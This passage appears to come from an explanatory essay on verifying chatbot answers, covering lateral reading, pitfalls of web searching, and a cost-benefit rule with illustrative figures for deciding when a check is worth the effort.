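Readers can also learn to check for themselves. The best-known method comes from Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University, who watched 45 people (historians, professional fact-checkers and Stanford undergraduates) evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study it, so they judged it by things its owner controlled, such as its design and its description of itself. The fact-checkers left almost at once and opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it, which Wineburg and McGrew called lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in less time.

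Studying a fluent AI answer more closely reveals little about whether it is accurate, though it is tempting to do that or to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. To that extent, the advice to leave the page applies even more strongly to chatbots than to websites.

Lateral reading does not transfer completely to chatbot answers. A lateral reader asks who is behind a page, but knowing which company made the chatbot hardly helps her judge one answer on poultry. She has to look up the claim itself or apply the method to the pages that the answer cites. Even a reputable source may not support the sentence that cites it, as Xu and colleagues found with Google's AI Overviews, so she needs to read the relevant passage as well as find out who published it.

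Searching also takes skill. In Aslett and colleagues' experiments, Americans who searched for more information about false news stories became more likely to believe them, partly because they copied the stories' wording into the search box. A cook who types "freezing kills bacteria" may likewise get pages that repeat the mistake. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment said they had checked carefully with web searches and felt very confident, but got only half the answers right.

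Training should therefore cover what to search for, and any test of that training with AI answers should include right answers as well as wrong ones. Students who learn that chatbots make mistakes could easily come to distrust everything chatbots produce. They would then score well in an experiment that showed them only errors, even if they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

### When a check pays

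The simple rule for checking, which compares the effort with the chance of an error times the harm, assumes that a check always catches the error. A fuller version allows for checks that miss. The figures in this illustration are invented. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *d* the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, and *L* the loss if the error goes uncaught. The reader should check when

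(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > cost of checking.

A check that catches 80% of errors is worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8 if the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost $200.

The worth of a check depends heavily on *d*, and 80% may be too high. When Theta was wrong and people opened a source, they ended up with the right answer only 37% of the time, although the sources were mostly accurate. If *d* were 37%, the same check would be worth $3.70. *d* is lower when questions are hard or when people glance at a link's title instead of reading the page.

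The rule also assumes that a check never does harm. Suppose that when the answer is right, there is a 2% chance that a misleading page persuades her to abandon it, again at a loss of $200. The expected cost is 0.95 × 0.02 × $200 = $3.80, which reduces the original $8 to $4.20. Even a small chance of this mistake matters because most answers are right.

If the cook values her time at $20 an hour and needs one minute to find the USDA's page on freezing, checking costs her about 33 cents. With *p* at 95% and *d* at 80%, checking is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than about $8, and a bout of food poisoning costs far more. If the chatbot were right 99% of the time on questions like hers, the threshold would rise to about $42, and it would still be worthwhile to check. The rule counts only errors, so it leaves out what she gains from checking an answer that is right but shallow, such as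 the page's advice on what to do after a power failure.
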